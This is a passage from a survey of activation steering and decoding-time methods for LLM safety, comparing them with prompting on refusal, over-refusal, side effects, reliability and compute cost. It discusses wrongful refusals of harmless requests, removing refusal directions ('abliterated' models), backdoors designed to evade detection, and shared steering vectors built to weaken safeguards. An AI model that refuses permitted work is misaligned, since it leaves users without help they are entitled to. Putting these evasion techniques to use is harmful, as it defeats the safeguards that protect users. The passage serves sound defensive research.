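A developer can also just tell the model to be safe in a system prompt. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can do it too. Any more complicated method ought to work better than a system prompt.

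The largest comparison of steering with prompting is about topics rather than safety. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, the team had another model write a prompt about the concept and put it before the instruction. The trained methods got up to 144 examples per concept. For steering, the team tried 14 strengths for each concept on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five other instructions.

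A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (small model, 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
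| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.105 |

The usual steering vector, the difference between two average activations, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, scored close to prompting on the small model but far below it on the larger one, which followed prompts much better. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

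Steering vectors did much better at recognising concepts than at adding them. Using the difference between averages to pick out texts that contained a concept scored 0.942, compared with 0.929 for asking a model directly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. This suggests that steering vectors may be more useful for deciding when to intervene than for making the intervention itself.

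Later work has improved some of the weaker scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the sparse autoencoder's features more carefully, which brought its score close to LoRA's but still well below prompting's.

It's uncertain how far these results apply to safety. A model can easily mention a bridge when asked, and nobody in the test was trying to stop it. But a jailbreak is often an instruction that competes with the system prompt, and steering doesn't rely on the model following the right one. Zhang and colleagues' contrastive method did beat an ordinary safety prompt, mostly on models with little safety training. But the main tests of SafeInfer compare it with other decoding methods, not with a safety prompt alone, so they don't show whether a few sentences of instructions would have worked nearly as well.

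System prompts can also increase wrongful refusals. Llama 2's original system prompt raised its full refusals on XSTest from 14% to 38%. Among the 5,000 alarming but harmless requests, that increase would add 1,200 refusals, about ten times as many as SafeInfer adds in the table but well under half of what SafeDecoding adds.

### Side effects on flattery, bias and honesty

A model can keep its MMLU score and still change in ways that matter to users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five ways of steering on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to refuse less, to make fewer false or unsupported statements, or to show less bias, and measured what happened on 18 datasets. They summarised the side effects as

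entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all the other tests)

If three other tests change by 1, −1 and 10 percentage points, the entanglement is √(102/3), or about 5.8 points. Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight.

Reasoning hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2% whichever behaviour the team steered. Social behaviours such as flattery, brand preference and attempts to keep the user talking changed most, with a degradation of 76% in the worst case. Removing refusals often made models more flattering and in some cases worsened their judgements about everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against false statements shifted models' agreement with political opinions by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Most papers on steering use tests of knowledge and mathematics to show that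 a model is unharmed, but these are the abilities that steering is least likely to damage.

Siu and colleagues steered models away from refusing, as an attacker would. They didn't test the opposite direction because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, and because their models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Their results are good evidence that refusal is tied to other behaviours, but they don't show whether steering toward refusal would make a model more or less flattering. Some side effects may be welcome. SafeInfer raised Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.298 to 0.390.

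Steering a model for other purposes can also affect its safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors consistently changed the attack success rate, and traced this to their partial overlap with the refusal direction. For example, a vector at 60 degrees to that direction pushes along it half as hard as a refusal vector of the same length.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a method that steers a model during fine-tuning so that it doesn't pick up a bad trait. Steering against false statements lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench by 39 to 85 percentage points across three models, much more than it reduced the false statements. Steering against flattery had small effects on safety that differed by model and by test. MMLU scores and coherence stayed about the same throughout. A developer who saw such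 a large, unplanned fall in attack success would want to check what else the model had begun to refuse.

### Moving the curve

A method can seem to preserve more helpfulness only because it changes the model less. To show that a method improves the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, researchers have to compare it with others at the same level of safety, or vary the strength of each and compare the full curves, as Shen and colleagues did for versions of Jailbreak Antidote.

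The most promising remedy is to steer the model only on suspicious requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Bruce Lee and colleagues tested CAST, which applies a refusal vector only when the model's hidden states suggest that a request is harmful. Qwen 1.5's refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from zero to 2.2%. Without the condition, the same vector raised refusals of both kinds of request indiscriminately. But the harmless requests were everyday instructions, which are easier to tell apart from harmful ones than XSTest's questions.

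*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the on-off condition with a matrix that computes a separate push for each request. The matrix has to give almost no push for a sample of harmless requests and the full refusal vector for harmful ones. Suppose harmless requests have the hidden state (1, 3) and harmful ones (3, 1). Multiplying a state by (3/8, −1/8), number by number, and adding the products gives 0 for the harmless state and 1 for the harmful one, which can serve as the steering strength. A request halfway between, at (2, 2), gets a strength of 0.5. A harmless question that sounds alarming therefore gets almost no push only if its hidden state resembles those of the harmless sample.

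The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. The attacks are seven kinds of jailbreak, applied to 100 questions from AdvBench.

| | Jailbreaks stopped | XSTest safe questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 65.0 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 | 84.8 | 47.3 | 81.0 |
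| CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 31.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84.0 |

The fixed vector stopped every attack but made the model refuse nearly all of the safe XSTest questions. With AlphaSteer, the model resisted more attacks and answered more harmless questions than with Jailbreak Antidote. Changing the strength of a fixed vector could not improve both. Increasing AlphaSteer's strength stopped more attacks with little change in the model's usefulness, while the other methods made the model less useful as they made it safer.

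With CAST, the model answered 90% of the alarming questions but none of the mathematics problems, apparently because CAST's condition misclassified them as harmful. A faulty condition can fail on requests that nobody would think to check. CAST may have been badly set up in this test, since Hegazy and colleagues found that it lowered the same model's MMLU score by only about one point.

Most of this evidence comes from teams testing their own methods. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) plotted full trade-off curves for three models and found that its method, which sets a steering strength for each token, did better than AlphaSteer on all three. AlphaSteer did especially badly in that test on Qwen2.5-7B, although its developers had reported that it stopped 97.3% of jailbreaks on that model with little loss of ability. The gated adapter CLEAR refused fewer harmless requests than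 an ungated adapter on a Llama model, but more on a Gemma model.

Siu and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they had no method of their own to promote. When they used steering to remove refusals, adding a condition like CAST's kept it about as effective as their strongest setting, with far smaller side effects. The condition helped less with bias because it often switched steering on when it shouldn't have. A condition can therefore improve the trade-off between effectiveness and side effects if the target requests are easy to recognise.

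An engineer can also modify the vector itself. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) start with a refusal vector and harmless prompts that it makes the model refuse. They then search for a new vector that has the same effect on harmful prompts but keeps the later hidden states for those harmless prompts close to normal. They report a better trade-off than with the original vector.

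Steering can also aim for a safe answer instead of a refusal. *ALTSTEER* combines a push toward refusing with a push toward a constructive alternative, and coordinates the two as the answer develops. If a harmless question triggers this steering, the user may still get something useful, so each mistake does less harm. But the model won't necessarily make fewer mistakes. Joad and colleagues steered along 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as moral objections, requests for more detail and "As an AI, I can't". The directions changed how the model refused, but all of them gave much the same trade-off between rightful and wrongful refusals.

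This remedy's effect is also hard to measure. If a judge counts a polite change of subject as an answer, the measured over-refusal rate falls even though the user still doesn't know how to stop the program. Training on better refusals may help more. According to Joad and colleagues, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim found in 2026 that models trained on reasons for refusing, instead of stock phrases, rejected fewer harmless requests and stayed as safe.

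## When does the safety gain fail to hold?

A developer who adopts one of these methods will use it with requests, models and users that its inventors never tested. An attack success rate is also an average, so it can fall even if the method makes some answers worse.

### Steering backfires on some inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They built ordinary steering vectors by subtracting average hidden states, and tested them on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For every question, they ran the model at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and subtracted its score for the other answer from its score for the answer showing the behaviour. The slope of a straight line through the seven results shows how well steering worked on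 that question. A negative slope means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

Suppose three questions have slopes of 3, 2 and −1. The average is positive, at about 1.3, but the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on one question in three. On several of the 40 sets, the real vectors backfired in this way on almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked much better when the target answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, even though the team had balanced the labels in the examples.

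The steering vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, though less well on average. They transferred best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. This suggests they may be less reliable against jailbreaks, which are designed to change how a model behaves. But most of the 40 behaviours tested were personality traits, and refusal may be easier to steer.

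Later work confirmed the problem. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of prompting a model for the examples used to make steering vectors. All seven produced vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) reports the same for 36 datasets on Llama 2, and adds that steering worked better when the two groups of examples separated cleanly along the vector. A developer could check both properties of the examples before steering a model.

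However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between how well separated the examples were and how well steering worked. The two studies may have measured different things. *What Can We Actually Steer?* used the gap between the two averages, which is hard to interpret without knowing how spread out the examples are. Two groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 20, while two groups only 1 apart hardly overlap if each has a spread of 0.1.

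Results vary between models too. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by contrasting a model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer. DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first Llama models. On TruthfulQA, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1's accuracy from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even though the researchers searched for the best settings for each.

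They also tested function vectors on up to 36 models and found that performance varied widely. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few influential attention heads, and SafeInfer builds its steering vector the same way. The tests involved antonyms, capital cities and translation rather than safety, but the variation is a reason to test SafeInfer again on each new model.

### Is the vector controlling the right thing?

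A vector can raise a test score without controlling the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions that asked whether an action was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). A vector that pushes a model from "taboo" toward "expected" could be changing its judgement or just making it favour the letter C. To find out which, they kept each vector the same and reassigned the letters among the answers.

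With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's score by 4.63 relative to the alternative. Under the five other letter assignments, the vectors mostly followed the letters. They still favoured the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while their effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The preference for the old letters almost disappeared when the team built the vectors from hidden states that came before the answer options. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors followed the meaning instead.

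Gao and colleagues also compared how published steering vectors for Llama 2 affected multiple-choice answers and written answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no measurable effect on written ones, while the flattery vector had the reverse pattern. Tests of attack success rate avoid this mismatch because the model has to write an answer.

A model may also describe itself differently from how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk and performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' answers and their behavior in the tasks. Steering a model to describe itself as cautious may therefore do little to reduce the risks it takes.

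### Do concepts have directions?

The usual explanation for why steering works is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its hidden states. The stronger form of the hypothesis adds that moving further along a direction should give more of the same concept, and that adding two directions should combine their concepts. For example, a vector for French plus a vector for formal writing should give formal French.

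Hewitt built counterexamples showing that the effects of steering vectors don't always scale or add predictably. One vector steers the model toward a different task at each of four strengths, so increasing its strength doesn't produce more of the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steer well toward their own task, but whose sum steers the model toward a third, unrelated task.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt found them by training, and his experiments don't show how often a vector made by averaging hidden states would behave the same way. He replies that such averages are odd objects too, that trained vectors generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural. His examples prove that the hypothesis can fail in ordinary language models, but not that it usually fails for refusal.

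Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works well. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) attributes this to a model's layers behaving almost linearly close to a given hidden state. This is compatible with Hewitt's results because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a function can be nearly linear in a small region without being linear overall. For example, the curve y = x² is almost straight near x = 1, where it rises, and near x = −1, where it falls. A vector could likewise work at the strengths and on the requests a developer tested, but have a different effect at other strengths or on other requests.

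In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors encode the concepts they are meant to, using sparse autoencoders to break down the vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into features. If a vector encodes its concept, the concept's own feature should be among the strongest. It was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. This could mean that the vectors change behaviour in some other way, or that the autoencoder's features are poorly labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from such features by labelling them more carefully, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

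The dispute matters to developers mainly because it affects how much testing they need to do. If the hypothesis were reliable, a test at one strength would be a good guide to nearby strengths, and two vectors that were safe separately would probably be safe together. Because it isn't reliable, developers should test every strength and combination that the product will use. This is a lot of work for methods such as Hegazy and colleagues' controller, which can choose any strength within a range.

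### Comparing with random directions

Adding a strong enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model and change its answers, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors applied at the same strength. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a random vector produced the intended behaviour at most 1% of the time in four settings, while vectors built from examples produced it about 95% of the time in the best setting.

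Testing against one random vector isn't enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on steering the events in a model's stories, in which the random vector changed the frequency of one type of event by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real vector still did much better, but a method with an effect of 8 points might have been no better than a random vector.

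Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. When each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 0 means a right angle. A random vector is therefore almost unrelated to the steering vector, and beating it doesn't show that the steering vector captures the intended concept.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used harder comparisons to test a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

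| 320 vectors of each type | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the hidden states | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same examples, with the two members of each pair swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The real vector beat all the random directions, but it did not beat the third group by the margin the team had set in advance. That group was an unusually hard test because random swapping often leaves much of the original vector intact. The four vectors that did better had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real one, so they were nearly copies of it.

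Despite the large average gain, the vector moved results clearly in the wrong direction on at least seven of 128 questions. The seventh-lowest effect was −1.5. None of the improvements in accuracy carried over to new data.

### An attempt to switch off backdoors

A random control was decisive in *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), a study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Ghost Hunt* notes that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction. Most come from individuals, and a user would struggle to tell if one also contained a backdoor.

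The team tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took their first steering direction from a probe, a simple classifier of hidden states, using six questions that Anthropic published for detecting models with hidden behaviours. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

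Detecting a behaviour is a different task from changing it, because a probe can use anything that accompanies the behaviour, including parts of the hidden state that don't influence it. The steering vectors in AxBench were likewise far better at recognising concepts than at adding them.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger by training steering vectors to produce the backdoor's known effect and then interpreting those vectors. This worked in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

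Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of error, a one-letter answer is error-free 99% of the time, but a 300-token answer is error-free only 5% of the time. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends measuring perplexity on high-quality text as well as benchmark scores.

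### When the judge is wrong

Scoring written answers again requires a judge, which may be unreliable. Steering changes how a model writes, so the judge may not recognise harm equally well in answers written before and after steering. A judge with a constant error rate would distort both sets of figures in the same way.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are unsafe, both before and after steering. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers from the original model. After steering, the model hedges and apologises while still helping, so the judge catches only 60%. If the judge never flags a safe answer, the measured attack success rate falls from 36% to 24%, although the model is no safer.

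The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from every condition in each study, because a judge that works well in one study may not work in another. Gao and colleagues did this with 180 answers covering each model, behaviour and steering strength, and the combined scores of their three judges agreed closely with the human scores (correlation 0.93). Luo and colleagues' automated judge scored only 0.56 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, so they relied on three human raters instead. Those ratings showed that steering helped one model correct factual errors but didn't establish this for the other.

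### Users who keep trying

Many safety tests use a fixed list of attacks. SafeInfer's tests, for example, included five standard jailbreaks. But a determined user can read a refusal, change the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a persistent attacker can still have a high chance of success when each attempt is unlikely to work.

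Defences that do well against fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. A stronger test would measure how skilled attackers' success against the defended model grows with the number of attempts.

Some of the closest evidence comes from research on backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection techniques, including against a backdoor designed to evade them, and found that none reliably exposed backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes experiments in which the adversarial backdoor was trained to keep the model's hidden states looking normal. Methods that steer only when the hidden states look harmful rely on the same kind of signal. An ordinary user can't train that signal away but might avoid triggering it with the right wording.

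Steering for another purpose can also weaken refusals. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that someone can share a vector that does its advertised, harmless job but is deliberately built to make the model easier to misuse. A developer who adds any steering vector, even one for tone, should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Changes to the weights can also leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Edits such as ROSI don't try to remove knowledge, since they only make the model more likely to refuse. This may be enough when users can only send messages, but someone who has downloaded the weights can change them again.

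### Larger models, long tasks and tools

Most of the evidence on safety steering comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest models tested have about 70 billion. Outside researchers can't steer the hidden states of leading closed models, so there is very little public evidence about how well these methods would work on them.

An informal blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that steering may get harder as models improve. Its author tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write simple programs, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The post also points to evidence that Llama 3.3 70B can recover from steering partway through an answer. Steering would stop being useful if the strength needed to change a model's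 behaviour rose above the strength that breaks the model.

This is weak evidence about safety. The author tested the simplest kind of steering on only a few factual questions and five programming problems, and suspects that false facts are particularly hard to steer toward. One commenter reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. Jailbreak Antidote also worked very well on the two largest models in its tests. Steering toward refusal strengthens a tendency these models already have, while the owl vector had to override something the model had learned.

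A reasoning model's visible working can contain harmful material even when its final answer is safe, so testing only the final answers could miss much of what a steering method needs to prevent. *Chain of Risk* (2026) therefore evaluates both the reasoning and the answer. Its steering method has a separate direction for each of several safety principles and applies only some of them at a time.

Agents use tools to act for a user, so the harm may be an action rather than text. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) develops safety steering for agents that work through a command line over many turns. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares steering with a one-line safety reminder in cases where an agent had complied with an attacker. The steering moved the agent's hidden states back toward the average of those seen in harmless situations. An attempt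 counted as a success only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and still pursued the user's task.

At its best strength, steering succeeded 68% of the time, more often than the reminder. The researchers still considered the reminder more effective in practice, presumably in part because it doesn't need a carefully chosen strength. In 32 harmless situations with Qwen3-14B, the agent still made a tool call every time after the reminder, and chose the same function in 94% of cases. But each test covered a single decision, and an agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task, so even a small change in each decision could affect the final result.

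## How much computing do these methods save?

Banerjee and Mukherjee recommend decoding-time steering partly because it avoids extensive retraining. But retraining happens once, while a method that acts during generation adds computation for every token. In a popular product, this added computation can eventually exceed what retraining would have used, even if the method takes little computing to set up.

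### Counting operations

A model with N parameters performs roughly 2N operations to generate a token, because it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The usual estimate for training, which *DATE-LM* (2025) follows, is about 6N operations per token of training text. Of these, 2N are for the same computation as in generation, 2N for tracing the error back through the layers, and 2N for working out how to change each weight.

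LoRA freezes the original weights, so training skips nearly all the work of updating them and takes roughly 4N arithmetic operations per token for a model with N weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* shows that, for one matrix with n rows and n columns, full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-and-add steps per token and an adapter of rank r takes 2n² + 6nr. When n is 4,096 and r is 8, LoRA needs 67% as many steps as full fine-tuning.

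LoRA saves only about a third of the operations in each training step, even though it trains less than 1% of the parameters. The total saving can be smaller if LoRA learns more slowly and needs more steps. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a rank-8 adapter on a small Qwen model needed 1.56 times as many training steps as full fine-tuning, which brought its total computing to 95% of that of full fine-tuning. That figure comes from a single run.

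The memory saving is much larger, because full fine-tuning has to store several extra numbers for every weight it trains. Mao and colleagues cite a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 gigabytes and LoRA needed about 23, which fits on one consumer graphics card. LoRA was also 1.9 times as fast.

### When a second model costs more than training

Training a LoRA adapter on 10 million tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 4 × 7 billion × 10 million, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷, operations. A second model of the same size, running beside the first, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. After 20 million tokens, or 100,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the second model has used as much computing as the LoRA training. The second model also has to read users' requests, so those tokens count toward the 20 million.

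Whatever the size of the model, a second model of equal size will have used as much compute as the LoRA run once it has processed twice as many tokens. Many safety datasets are far smaller than 10 million tokens. For a LoRA run on 1,000 examples of 300 tokens, each used three times, the second model would reach that point after only 9,000 answers.

The table compares several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. It assumes that computing a steering vector takes 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, and that training a harm-tuned model takes three rounds of full fine-tuning on 100 examples of 200 tokens each.

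| | Operations to set up | Extra operations per token | Total after 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4,096 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Harm vector subtracted from the weights | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| LoRA on 10 million tokens, merged | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Harm-tuned model run beside the original | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

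Methods such as SafeInfer need little computing to set up but a lot to run, because they contrast two full-size models throughout the answer. After a billion tokens, the second model has used 50 times as much computing as the LoRA run. Fine-tuning takes more computing at first but adds none afterward. Steering vectors and merged harm vectors need little computing either to set up or to run, so the claim that they are resource-efficient is well supported.

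A steering vector takes more computing than the table shows, because someone has to choose its strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the usual search, which tries 14 strengths on a set of test instructions. With 500 instructions and answers of 200 tokens, the search would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, 14 times as many as computing the vector. If a judge model with 70 billion parameters read all the answers, that would add 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 70% of the computing used by the LoRA run. Fine-tuned models need testing too, so for small updates the testing can take more computing than the update itself.

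### Measured time and memory

Operation counts are a poor guide to how long a user waits. As *TaxBreak* (2026) explains, a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Servers handle many users' requests together to keep the hardware busy during generation. A short software delay at every token can therefore add more to the wait than a lot of extra arithmetic.

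Steering vectors can slow a model much more than the number of added operations suggests. Adding a vector at one layer of Llama 2 7B should increase the number of operations by about 0.00003%. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown on a 1.5-billion-parameter model running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. When requests were handled together, steering all 28 layers reduced the number of tokens per second by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. With one request at a time, the reduction for short answers was 21%.

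In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), steering a robot-control model raised the time per call from 127 to 159 milliseconds. A more complicated form of steering took about as long as a simple one, so the delay came from the software "hook" that interrupts the model rather than from the arithmetic. Better software could remove much of this delay. EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as one research library and 22.3 times as fast as another, although most of that gap probably comes from vLLM, the software it is built on.

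Using a network to compute a new vector for each request takes more computing than using a fixed one. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that one such network made prompt processing take more than three times as long, while fixed vectors added almost no time.

Merged weight edits add no operations per token, but they can change how many tokens a model writes. *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports that a reasoning model edited with task arithmetic averaged 14,241 seconds in timing tests, compared with 3,087 for the original. The most likely explanation is that the edited model wrote longer answers. An edit that replaces long harmful answers with short refusals would save time.

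**Unmerged adapters** add a little computation at every token. *DR-LoRA* (2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter on a mixture-of-experts model adds 3.1% to the operations. But one server can keep a single copy of the model and many adapters for different customers, whereas each merged version needs its own full copy. A gated adapter such as CLEAR can't be merged because its strength changes with the request.

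**Prefixes** mostly affect the wait before the first token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* calculates that putting 100 extra tokens before a 20-token request to Llama 2 7B multiplies the computation for the prompt by about six, but adds only 0.4% to the computation for each generated token. With a 16,000-token prompt, the extra tokens account for less than 1% of the prompt computation. The 50-token safety patch from Arif and colleagues should add about half as much computation as the 100 tokens. A server can also process the patch once and reuse the result, since nothing comes before it.

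**Two-model decoding** varies the most in how much computing it needs. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) blends a small safe model's predictions into the first few tokens, usually six, then lets the original model finish alone. This roughly doubled the response time. The default version, in which the original model finishes three candidate answers and a judge picks the safest, took about five times as long as ordinary generation. Blending six tokens should add only a few per cent to the number of operations, so the doubling must come mostly from the software or from longer answers.

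It's unclear what using three candidates adds. Chawla and colleagues state in one place that a single candidate gives about 80% of the safety gain, and in another that removing the judge leaves refusals of harmful requests unchanged or slightly higher. They also found that over-refusal on XSTest rose by 6.4 percentage points without the judge.

Storing a second 7-billion-parameter model takes about 13 gigabytes. Contrasting two prompts on one model avoids that storage but still roughly doubles the operations.

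### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

A second model can also save time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which is faster than generating them one by one. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small model that is safer than the large one, so its drafts both speed up the answer and steer it toward safety.

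Their small model is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with Qi and colleagues' method for deeper alignment, so it can return to refusing after a harmful start. The large model stays unchanged. The software then works as follows:

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens.
2. The large model computes its own next-token distribution at each of the three positions in parallel.
3. At each position, the software combines the two distributions and picks a token. If it matches the draft, the software moves on to the next position. If not, it keeps the new token, discards the remaining drafts and returns to step 1.
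4. After every seven tokens, the software calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the combined distribution accepted.
5. A high match ratio suggests a harmless request, and the software favours usefulness. A low one suggests that the large model is complying where the small one would refuse, and the software favours safety.

The threshold starts at 0.6, so the method favours usefulness with five matches out of seven (0.71) and safety with three (0.43). The threshold falls while the mode stays the same, because the two models' outputs tend to match more as an answer goes on.

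The software combines the distributions with SafeDecoding's formula, using the small model as the expert. For the Llama 2 models, it multiplies the difference between the two models' probabilities by 0.3 in the useful mode and 0.8 in the safe mode, whereas SafeDecoding multiplies it by 3. If the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, and the small model, TinyLlama, gives them 0.10 and 0.80, then "Sure" gets 0.59 and "Sorry" about 0.28 in the useful mode. In the safe mode, they get 0.24 and 0.65.

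The modes also choose from different sets of tokens. The useful mode normally uses tokens that both models rank highly, but falls back on the large model's list if that model's top choices are missing. The safe mode allows the top ten tokens from either model, so a refusal stays available even when the large model gives it a very low probability. Every answer starts in the useful mode and can't switch until the eighth token, so the small model has to be able to recover from a bad start.

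The team tested this with 330 harmful requests, starting each answer with part of a harmful response.

| | Time per token, compared with no defence | ASR after 20 harmful tokens | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.92 | 68.8% → 10.3% | 24.6 → 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 34.2% → 5.8% | 15.9 → 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.71 | 32.4% → 5.5% | 32.3 → 26.5 |

SafeDecoding barely reduced these attacks because it corrects only the first two tokens, and it took 2% to 7% longer per token than no defence. Fine-tuning the large model directly for deeper alignment protected Llama 2 7B about as well as the two-model method, but on Llama 3.1 8B it lowered the GSM8K score from 81.8 to 10.3, while the two-model method lowered it to 75.2. SafeDecoding did better against three ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna, which succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, compared with 8% to 18% for the two-model method.

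The baseline for the speed results seems to be ordinary generation, so a company that already uses speculative decoding might see no speedup. The method also saves time but increases the number of operations. The two models together perform about 16% more operations per token than Llama 2 7B alone if all three drafted tokens match, and about 74% more if each round yields only two tokens.

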